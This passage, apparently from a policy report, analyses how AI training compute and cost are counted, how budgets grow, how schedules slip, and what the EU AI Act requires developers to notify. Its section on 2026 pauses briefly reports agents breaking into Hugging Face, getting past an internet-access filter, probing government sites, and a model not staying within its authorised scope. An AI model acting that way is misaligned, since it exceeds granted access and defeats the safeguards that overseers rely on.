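
**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The developer must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the best ten. Erben and colleagues would count only the training on the ten, provided another model could reuse the data. If the model that writes the samples is the same size as the one that learns from them, generating 100 takes 200 units of compute (two operations per parameter for each token) and training on ten takes 60. The Commission would therefore count 260 units, and Erben and colleagues would count 60.

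They argue that synthetic data resemble text written by people, whose production nobody counts, and that an auditor would struggle to identify synthetic data in a dataset. They also want to treat companies that make their own data the same as companies that buy it. But they acknowledge that their rule is hard to reconcile with the Act, because recital 111 explicitly lists synthetic data generation.

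In distillation, a model learns to imitate a teacher, which is usually larger. The student's compute total leaves out the teacher's training run, even though the student got much of its ability from it. For example, a student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is counted at that figure even if its teacher took 5 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues defend this exclusion on practical grounds, since nobody can say how much of the compute behind a teacher ends up as better training material. But a teacher that its developer never releases may then be missing from everyone's figures, unless another rule covers it.

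In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task can take far more compute than adjusting the model based on them. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it only about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the attempts because these depend on what the model can do at the time and would be of little use for training another model.

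The question has become more important for language models too. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pretraining, which improved the model's reasoning.

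**Safety work.** The Commission doesn't count compute used for tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, because these only diagnose problems. It does count training a model to behave safely, because that adjusts the model's parameters. This could lead a developer close to a threshold to cut back on safety training to stay under it. Erben and colleagues still oppose an exemption because safety and capability are hard to separate, and safety techniques can themselves make a model more capable. They are probably right, since an exemption would let a developer label much of its ordinary training as safety work. Listing safety training separately in an itemised report would let an overseer see whether it accounts for an overrun, while keeping it in the total.

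**Combined models.** If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, the Commission adds up the compute behind the merged parameters and gets 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models mostly reuses the abilities those models already have. They admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. The Forum's rule, which is usually the more lenient, appears to give 10^26 FLOP if the developer trains the combined model further.

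The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in low totals. Most of its exclusions reduce either the total or the number of reports. But the Commission has adopted the same position on discarded branches and repeated calculations, so it would be unfair to treat the brief as mere lobbying.

The more inclusive approach isn't always stricter either. Erben and colleagues would let a developer certify that the techniques it hasn't itemised come to less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks about one of them. For Cedar, 20% is 10^26 FLOP, which equals the entry threshold in the revoked US executive order.

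### From operations to dollars

A developer that rents its chips can add up its bills. Outsiders usually have to work back from the training compute, as do Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour. If Cedar runs on H100s at 40% utilisation, each chip does about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour and the plan needs about 351 million chip-hours. At $2.85 per chip-hour, that comes to $1 billion.

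Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour and for pretraining utilisation between 15% and 35% on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. Across those ranges, the highest cost for the same number of operations is nearly five times the lowest.

Under their method, cost can also grow while compute stays the same. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of the time generating attempts, and 10% is a reasonable figure on their assumptions. At that rate, an operation costs four times as much as it does at 40%. If Cedar's developer moved a tenth of the planned compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the total would stay at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the cost would rise by 30%. This change would trigger an exception report set at 15% cost growth but not a compute threshold.

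For some models, outsiders know more about the chips used than about the operations performed. Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and the high ones $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be near either end, but an outsider could hardly use such an estimate to detect a 15% overrun.

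A developer that owns its chips pays no rent for them, so it has to spread their purchase price over their useful life, which accountants call depreciation, and add electricity, buildings and maintenance. Suppose each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network (these figures are invented). That is $1.14 an hour over four years of constant use, or $0.76 over six. Cedar's chip-hours would then cost about $400 million or $267 million, depending only on how long the company expects its chips to last. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $39 million. A developer that lengthened its estimate of useful life halfway through a run could hide a real overrun.

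Staff costs are harder to allocate to a single run because the same researchers may work on several models in one month, and much of their work comes before anyone has defined a run. The estimates by Epoch AI and by Denain and Wu cover only computing. A cost report could also leave out salaries, provided it says so and doesn't start including them in a later estimate.

Outsiders can't settle these questions from company accounts. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute that it was amortising, or spreading, over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in total. A guess of three years would have made the total $6 billion. The figures came from documents for investors dated September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Z.ai, a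 Chinese developer that went public in January 2026, disclosed what it paid other companies for research computing but gave no separate figure for the hardware it owned, as Denain and Wu point out.

### What DeepSeek's $6 million covered

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had cost under $6 million. The figure drew attention because American developers were spending far more. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said the figure covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments.

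How much those would add is unknown, but other companies' spending gives an idea. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6% of all spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same range, all its research and development compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the percentages cover about a year of releases, not a single model.

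The cost of a run can also be counted as the purchase price of the hardware. Erben and colleagues put DeepSeek's cluster at 2,048 H800s, which would supply 2.8 million chip-hours in about 57 days. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would have cost about $61 million to buy. A newcomer repeating the run on its own chips would have to spend that much before starting, but could use them for other work afterwards.

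These figures could all be correct. The $6 million is a fair estimate of what the final run would cost someone who rented chips and already knew what to do. An overseer could learn little from it about what DeepSeek spent to reach that point. If they compared it with another company's annual research budget, they would find a huge difference, mostly because the two figures include different costs.

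The percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's depends partly on Hailuo 02, a video model that Denain and Wu estimated cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models from the training total lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to about 12%. All the percentages are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

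### Run, model, family or year?

Even after settling the inclusion rules, a developer has to decide which training runs each total covers. Suppose it pretrains a base model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and then makes three versions of it, for chat, programming and research, with a further 4 × 10^25 FLOP each. The largest single run took 4 × 10^26 FLOP, each finished version took 4.4 × 10^26, and the whole family took 5.2 × 10^26. Adding up the three versions as separate models gives 13.2 × 10^26, because this counts the base model three times.

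The Frontier Model Forum would have the developer report only the best version in a fixed period, such as six months, arguing that assessing every version would be extremely expensive and add little. The European Commission counts the large pretraining run and anything the same developer later builds from it as one model. Under that definition, the total seems to be 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although the Commission's guidelines don't include an example with several versions.

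The Forum's rule has a serious drawback for budgeting, because a developer could double its spending on the other two versions without changing its report. The family total would rise, but it would not show which version accounted for the increase.

A year's research compute is the hardest total to evade, because it includes experiments, failed runs and models that are never released to the public, but it is also the least informative about any one of them. The annual total can rise even as individual runs shrink, so compute can appear to fall in a run-by-run record. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Years and runs also cover different periods, so to compare them Denain and Wu had to match each period's spending with the models released about three months later.

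Continuous training makes the choice harder still. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may keep updating a model indefinitely, with no clear beginning or end. Such a run has no total cost or completion date against which to measure overruns. They suggest that the developer should notify regulators once it commits to training that it expects will cross the threshold within a set time. An overseer could similarly set a baseline by asking for the compute and cost planned for the next 12 months.

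Frequent updates alone can make a model's compute total depend on whether each update counts as a new run. Suppose Cedar's developer releases the model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then updates it every month, using 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP each time. If every update is a new run with its own baseline, the developer can file 12 small estimates in a year and meet each one exactly. If the updates count toward the original model, its training compute grows by 60% over the year, to 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

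## How fast do training budgets grow, and how do schedules slip?

Leading AI developers rarely publish the compute or cost of a training run, so most public figures are outside estimates, chiefly from Epoch AI. These estimates can be used to compare finished models, but not to measure how much a run's cost changed between the developer's first plan and the end of training, because the plan is seldom public.

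### How fast the largest runs have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate is based on the five largest models at any given time and has a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold at the low end of that range and 216-fold at the high end.

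The growth rate of cost is less certain. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Epoch AI now gives a rate of 3.5-fold a year, which is outside that interval, but it doesn't state a period or a margin of error. Over two years, cost would grow about sixfold at the slower rate and about twelvefold at the faster one.

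The faster rate fits better with the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023. Five times as much compute a year later should therefore cost about 3.4 times as much (5 ÷ 1.49), if utilisation stays the same and other costs grow at the same rate as spending on chips.

Epoch AI also publishes cost estimates for individual models, in 2023 dollars. They cover energy and a share of the hardware's purchase price, but not staff. Leaving out staff is a big omission, because Fattorini and colleagues found that staff and chips each cost tens of millions of dollars per model for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

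| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $2 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | $30 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $50 million |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | $30 million |
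| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | $500 million |

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 3.9-fold a year and cost about threefold, both somewhat below Epoch AI's current rates. The growth was very uneven. Llama 3.1 405B cost about a quarter more than GPT-4 had 16 months earlier, and a year later Grok 4 cost ten times as much as Llama. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 but cost less, perhaps because Google makes its own AI chips.

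A single developer's training compute can grow just as irregularly. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, the model between the two in the table, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. By that estimate, xAI (now called SpaceXAI) increased its training compute about 15-fold from Grok-2 to Grok-3 but only about 9% from Grok-3 to Grok 4, and the industry's average growth rate would have predicted neither increase well.

### What outsiders know about the latest models

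In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about the size of the invented run Cedar. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost up to July 2026. It finds that the record grew roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which also suggests that Grok 4 still held it.

Developers have probably trained larger models since, but Epoch AI's published lists contain no estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026, including OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Figures circulating online are guesses based on assumed chip counts and training times. If Grok 4 was on the fivefold trend and the trend has held, the largest run of November 2026 would have taken about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, but this extrapolation is not an estimate for any actual model.

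The figures for older models are often rough as well. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Two estimates of the training compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, differ by a factor of two to nine. Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels that estimate low-precision. Epoch AI's separate ranges for the size of the cluster and the length of the run imply 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

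Developers sometimes volunteer cost figures. Simon Willison (2025) notes on his blog that Anthropic contacted a writer after publication to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. From comments like these, Epoch AI could only place the model's compute between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Even a true statement that a model is below an entry threshold can therefore leave its compute uncertain by a factor of nine.

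### A smaller run in a larger budget

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI instead used less compute for GPT-5 than for the previous model, GPT-4.5.

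The main reason was that, from about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made tripling the training that follows pretraining at least as useful as tripling pretraining itself. This later training had been tiny by comparison. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could use the new methods to match the result with $20 million and $2 million. These numbers are rough, and the saving varies from one test to another.

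OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-5 as much compute as GPT-4.5 by extending the later training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the spare compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted by Transformer, believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as "a big disaster" because a smaller Claude model was better at programming.

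While the final run shrank, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose by 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company's total capacity grew even faster, from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 served its customers.

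A budget can grow while the final run shrinks, because most research compute goes to other work. Based on the shares that Denain and Wu calculated, final runs accounted for about $480 million of the $5 billion spent on research compute at OpenAI, $27 million of $216 million at Z.ai and $32 million of $141 million at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

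Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works and need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few for either result to mean much. The article also assumes inconsistent utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, with 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that part of a run two to five times as expensive.

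Final runs account for a small share of research compute spending. A 15% overrun on OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would have been $72 million, about 1.4% of its research compute budget, while a 15% rise in the whole budget would have been $750 million, more than the total cost of the final runs. An overseer who watched only final runs would therefore miss most of the spending, including experiments that might produce a dangerous model nobody had planned to release.

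Denain and Wu hoped to learn more when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public, but Anthropic's prospectus gave no separate figure for training.

### How long a run lasts

Epoch AI estimates, from 38 models, that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). If compute grows fivefold a year and runs get 1.4 times longer, the remaining 3.6-fold growth must come from more chips, faster chips or higher utilisation.

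Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. A larger model doesn't necessarily take longer to train if the developer has more chips. The blogger alby13 (2026) reports Musk as saying that pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model takes about two months at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's largest data centre. The company was training seven models there at once, so a report on the whole data centre would have combined seven schedules.

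There is also an economic limit on the length of a run, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and better methods. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35-fold a year for the same money and algorithms threefold, which multiplies to 4.05. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and a run of T years is stuck with the chips and methods available when it began. For a given budget, the effective compute is then proportional to:

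T ÷ 4.05^T

This is highest at T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.715 years, or about 8.6 months. A full year of training would achieve about 6% less. Because the underlying rates are uncertain, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit. It expects runs to reach the limit around May 2027, but possibly as late as September 2029.

Epoch AI thinks that a developer can, with some engineering effort, add new chips in the middle of a training run. The run could then finish on schedule but use far more compute than planned, which a limit on delay would not detect.

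The six-month delay limits used for weapons and spacecraft seem very loose for runs this short. Even at the long end of Epoch AI's range, the GPT-4.5 run could have taken twice as long without exceeding a six-month limit.

### Interruptions and restarts

Many interruptions are routine. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and most came from faulty hardware. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training so they can restart from the latest one. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. At that rate, a five-month run would lose at most about two weeks, which a developer can allow for in its first schedule.

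Training can go wrong even when the hardware works. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) describes how the error of Google's largest PaLM model jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. This took little extra time, but a developer that discovers a fault late may have to repeat weeks of work.

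Larger clusters have more parts that can fail. In Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, is quoted as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to train it across several. For another tenfold increase, the first thing he wanted was fault tolerance, which lets a run continue when some of its hardware fails.

### Delays without a baseline

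Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model is late or was never due when they expected it. Many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and OpenAI released it in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. If so, the delay was largely technical, because OpenAI trained a very large model, found the result disappointing and moved to a different method. But the 2023 date was other people's expectation, and without a public schedule, outsiders can't tell how much of the 21-month gap was delay.

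SpaceXAI had planned to launch Grok 5 by the end of 2025, according to R&D World. Anna (2026) says in *What Is Grok 5?*, a blog post from the software company CometAPI, that the model was still in training in January 2026. On SpaceX's earnings call in August, Musk said it would be released before the end of 2026. That would be a delay of up to a year, for which there is no public technical explanation.

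Grok 5's size may also have changed during the delay. Anna cites a target of about 6 trillion parameters, while alby13 describes Grok 5 as the 10-trillion-parameter model. If the developer did enlarge it, two reports that gave only release dates would omit the more important change.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-bound reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, as it disclosed in September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

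The public therefore learned of the longer hold while it was still in force. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, the announcement came at least two weeks after the pause began. An overseer would also need OpenAI's original planned start date for the largest run to work out how late it was.

Anthropic's disclosure came later in the process. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A pause like this might not move any milestone, because the developer can use the chips for other training. An itemised report would show a change in activity that might not appear in a list of start and end dates.

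OpenAI's next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that it followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead links the pause to incidents during the summer. An overseer would want the developer to state the cause, because the date of a pause doesn't show which account is right.

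The disclosure came within five days of the incident, but OpenAI said only that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Under a six-month delay limit, a developer in that position would not have to file anything until it expected a milestone to slip by six months.

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By then OpenAI had trained a model good enough to test and had presumably spent most of the training budget, so a cost threshold would probably not have detected the decision to shelve it.

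In the latest documented change, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay its prospectus had mentioned in October. This is the only case here in which the law probably contributed to the disclosure, because US securities law requires companies selling shares to the public to disclose material risks. No AI law appears to have required any of these companies to announce a pause or a new release date. Rules on safety incidents might have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but a report of the attack would not have had to include a revised training schedule.

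## What must developers tell the European Commission about a training run, and when?

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission of any model that it expects to train with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the notice is often due before training begins. The notice gives one estimate of training compute and explains how the developer calculated it. It doesn't include a budget or a schedule, and the developer usually doesn't have to file again if the run grows.

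### The duty to notify

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose AI model (one that can handle a wide range of tasks) has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that could spread through the many products that rely on the model. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities at that level. The Commission can change this threshold and can designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

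Article 52, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 52* page with the July 2026 amendments, requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but it must follow the extra rules for systemic-risk models while the Commission decides. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the developer.

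The duty applies to developers anywhere in the world, but only for certain models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to notices about models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that trains a very large model only for its own research therefore doesn't seem to have to notify the Commission. The duty can still cover an internal model if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, which might include some of the unreleased teacher models used in distillation.

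### Planned compute and later training

Planned compute can trigger the duty because the two weeks run from the day the developer knows the model will pass the threshold. According to Recital 112 of the Act, developers can know this before training ends because training takes a lot of planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before they start the large pretraining run, since the planning happens before then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer should closely monitor both actual and expected compute.

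The Commission wants the notice to give the compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and to describe the estimation method, including any approximations.

Later training adds to the total, even after release, because the Commission treats whatever a developer builds on its own pretraining run as the same model. A developer may therefore notify the Commission only once about a base model it keeps improving for two years, but it must notify the Commission again each time it pretrains a new model.

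It is unclear whether compute used after release counts toward the notification threshold. Recital 111 counts compute that improves a model "prior to deployment", while the Commission tells developers to keep monitoring throughout the model's life. If a company releases a model at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 0.2 × 10^25 in updates, the Commission would presumably expect a notice, but the company could cite the recital to argue that none is required.

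Suppose a developer plans a 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP run called Alder (also invented, and much smaller than Cedar) and then extends it twice.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Compute used so far | Expected total | Must the developer notify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Pretraining starts | 0 | 0.80 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 April | Developer adds training data | 0.35 × 10^25 | 0.95 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| 10 June | Developer approves more reinforcement learning | 0.75 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes, by 24 June |
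| 1 August | Run reaches the threshold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Notice already due |

The duty to notify arises on 10 June, when the developer approves the second extension, more than seven weeks before the chips have done 10^25 operations. The developer will report a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but doesn't have to mention that the original plan was 0.8 × 10^25 or that the run has grown by half. A rule requiring a report when the expected total exceeds the original baseline by 15% would have applied in April, when the expected total rose by 19%.

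April is also the month when the developer's duty is least clear. Within the Commission's 30% margin, an estimate of 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP could turn out to be 1.2 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, a developer may have to notify once it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, but a developer whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring. A cautious company would notify in April, though it could defend waiting until June.

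### When does a developer know?

Erben and colleagues list six points at which a developer's knowledge of a run's compute improves. The timings are rough, because companies rarely describe how they plan their training.

| Point | Time relative to the start of training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before | Maximum compute available, approximate model size |
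| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, rough training plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Settings tested in experiments |
| Resource commitment | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months after | Actual total |

They propose that developers notify the Commission at the fourth point, when they commit resources to pretraining. By then the estimate is reliable, but the developer hasn't yet used most of the compute. The main drawback is that regulators get little time to prepare.

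The study gives different estimates of how long before training a developer commits its chips. The timeline puts it between a few days and two weeks, but the executive summary suggests one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another. Article 52 allows up to two weeks from that point to notify the Commission. A developer that commits its chips four weeks ahead must therefore notify at least two weeks before training starts, while one that commits them three days ahead could notify 11 days after the start.

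The argument for waiting until the fourth point is weak for the largest runs. Cedar's plan of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 50 times the threshold. Even if its developer's first estimate, made while planning the data centre, were ten times too high, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP. The developer would know this months before it committed the chips, and on a literal reading of Article 52 it would have to notify the Commission then. Uncertainty about the exact total is a good reason to wait only when a run is near the threshold, as Alder is.

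The figures in an earlier notice would be more likely to change, but that would be less of a problem if the developer had to update them.

### If a notified run keeps growing

Suppose another developer notifies the Commission of a run of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, then extends it until it reaches 6.0 × 10^25. Article 52 doesn't require a second notice. The instruction to monitor compute is for developers whose estimates are below the threshold, and this run was above it from the start. The Commission would still have a figure of 2.0 × 10^25 on file, a third of the actual total. The first notice wouldn't have been false, since it gave the developer's best estimate at the time.

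This makes sense if the notice is only meant to establish which rules apply, because the rules are the same at both sizes. They require the developer to keep assessing and reducing the model's risks, so it should be testing the larger model anyway. But the Commission may be preparing to evaluate a model trained with a third of the compute used for the one it eventually receives.

The Commission does treat extra training as significant when a different company does it. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original model had systemic risk, the second company must notify the Commission. The Commission chose this level because it expects that much extra training to change a model significantly.

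The one-third rule is the closest thing in the guidelines to a threshold for changes, but it doesn't apply to the company that trained the model. For a model of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 0.67 × 10^25. An outside company that added 0.7 × 10^25 would have to notify the Commission, while the original developer could add 4.0 × 10^25 without notifying it. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't foresee what others will do to its model, so its risk assessment won't cover their changes. That is a reasonable way to decide who must assess the risks, but it doesn't explain why the Commission should know less about the larger change.

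The original developer has to notify the Commission again only if the Commission has accepted its argument that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and any of the facts behind that decision then change substantially. For example, a company that won such an exemption for a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and then extended the run to 3 × 10^25 would probably have to notify again, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. This works like a material-change filing, where the trigger is a significant change defined in words rather than a number. Oddly, the developer of an exempted model has a stricter duty to update its figures than the developer of a model accepted as posing systemic risk.

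Erben and colleagues recommend three reports: an initial notice, a more detailed report when training is complete, and another when the model is final. The guidelines include only the first. With all three, the Commission would learn about the run's growth from 2.0 × 10^25 to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP when training ended, but not before.

The same study recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because regulators could struggle to evaluate every model above the current one. Its projections for the number of such models between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. If the Commission followed this advice, a developer whose run tripled from 2.0 × 10^25 to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP would not have to send even the first notice on the basis of the run's compute.

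### Documentation and the Code of Practice

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation up to date, unless the model qualifies for an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission expects developers to continue updating it throughout the model's life.

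However, the developer keeps the documentation and provides it only on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The updated total for the run in the example would therefore be in the company's files, but the AI Office might not know to ask for it. The duty applies only once a model is on the market, so the Commission can't rely on it for a current figure during the first training run.

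The Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the EU in July 2025, has a more active system of updates. It is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to giving the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk when they release it. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that a change, such as further training, has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable. They must also update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

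The Code combines exception reports with periodic ones, as the Pentagon did for weapons. But its reports begin at release and are about risk. A signatory could triple a run's compute before release without having to update the AI Office. After release, a large increase in compute would require an update only if it weakened the safety case.

Signing the Code has practical advantages for a developer. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies may face more requests for information, including about changes to their models. It also encourages informal cooperation during training and expects developers of the most advanced models to report proactively. The AI Office may learn a lot about a growing run through these contacts, but a developer that stays silent about its compute doesn't break any rule.

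### Money and dates

None of these rules requires a developer to report what a run costs. Erben and colleagues considered using cost instead of compute as the entry threshold, and estimated that 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million. They saw little advantage in this, because regulators would have to adjust the threshold as computing became cheaper, and because there is no agreement on whether to include staff or experiments. These are good objections to comparing all developers against one figure, but they are less persuasive against comparing a developer's estimate with its own earlier one, provided both cover the same costs.

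The rules don't cover planned dates either. The documentation includes training time, meaning how long the training took, but not whether it finished late. The Commission can roughly estimate from the date of the notice when a run might start, but not when it will end, which is the date testers need most. Erben and colleagues point out that if regulators need four weeks to set up an evaluation, they should hear from the developer at least four weeks before the model is complete.

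They would have developers include much of this information in the first notice. They suggest listing the chips allocated to each stage of training, the expected utilisation, the estimation method, the shortest and longest expected duration, and a timeline with milestones and a completion date. This would make a useful baseline, although it lacks a budget. The range of durations would be particularly helpful, because the Commission could tell whether a delayed run had exceeded the developer's own longest estimate.

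Little of the compute information needs to become public. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but Article 52 doesn't require the list to include compute figures.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. Companies already training or planning a model above the threshold for later release in the EU had until 16 August 2025 to notify the Commission. The Commission had no power to enforce the rules for the first year, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

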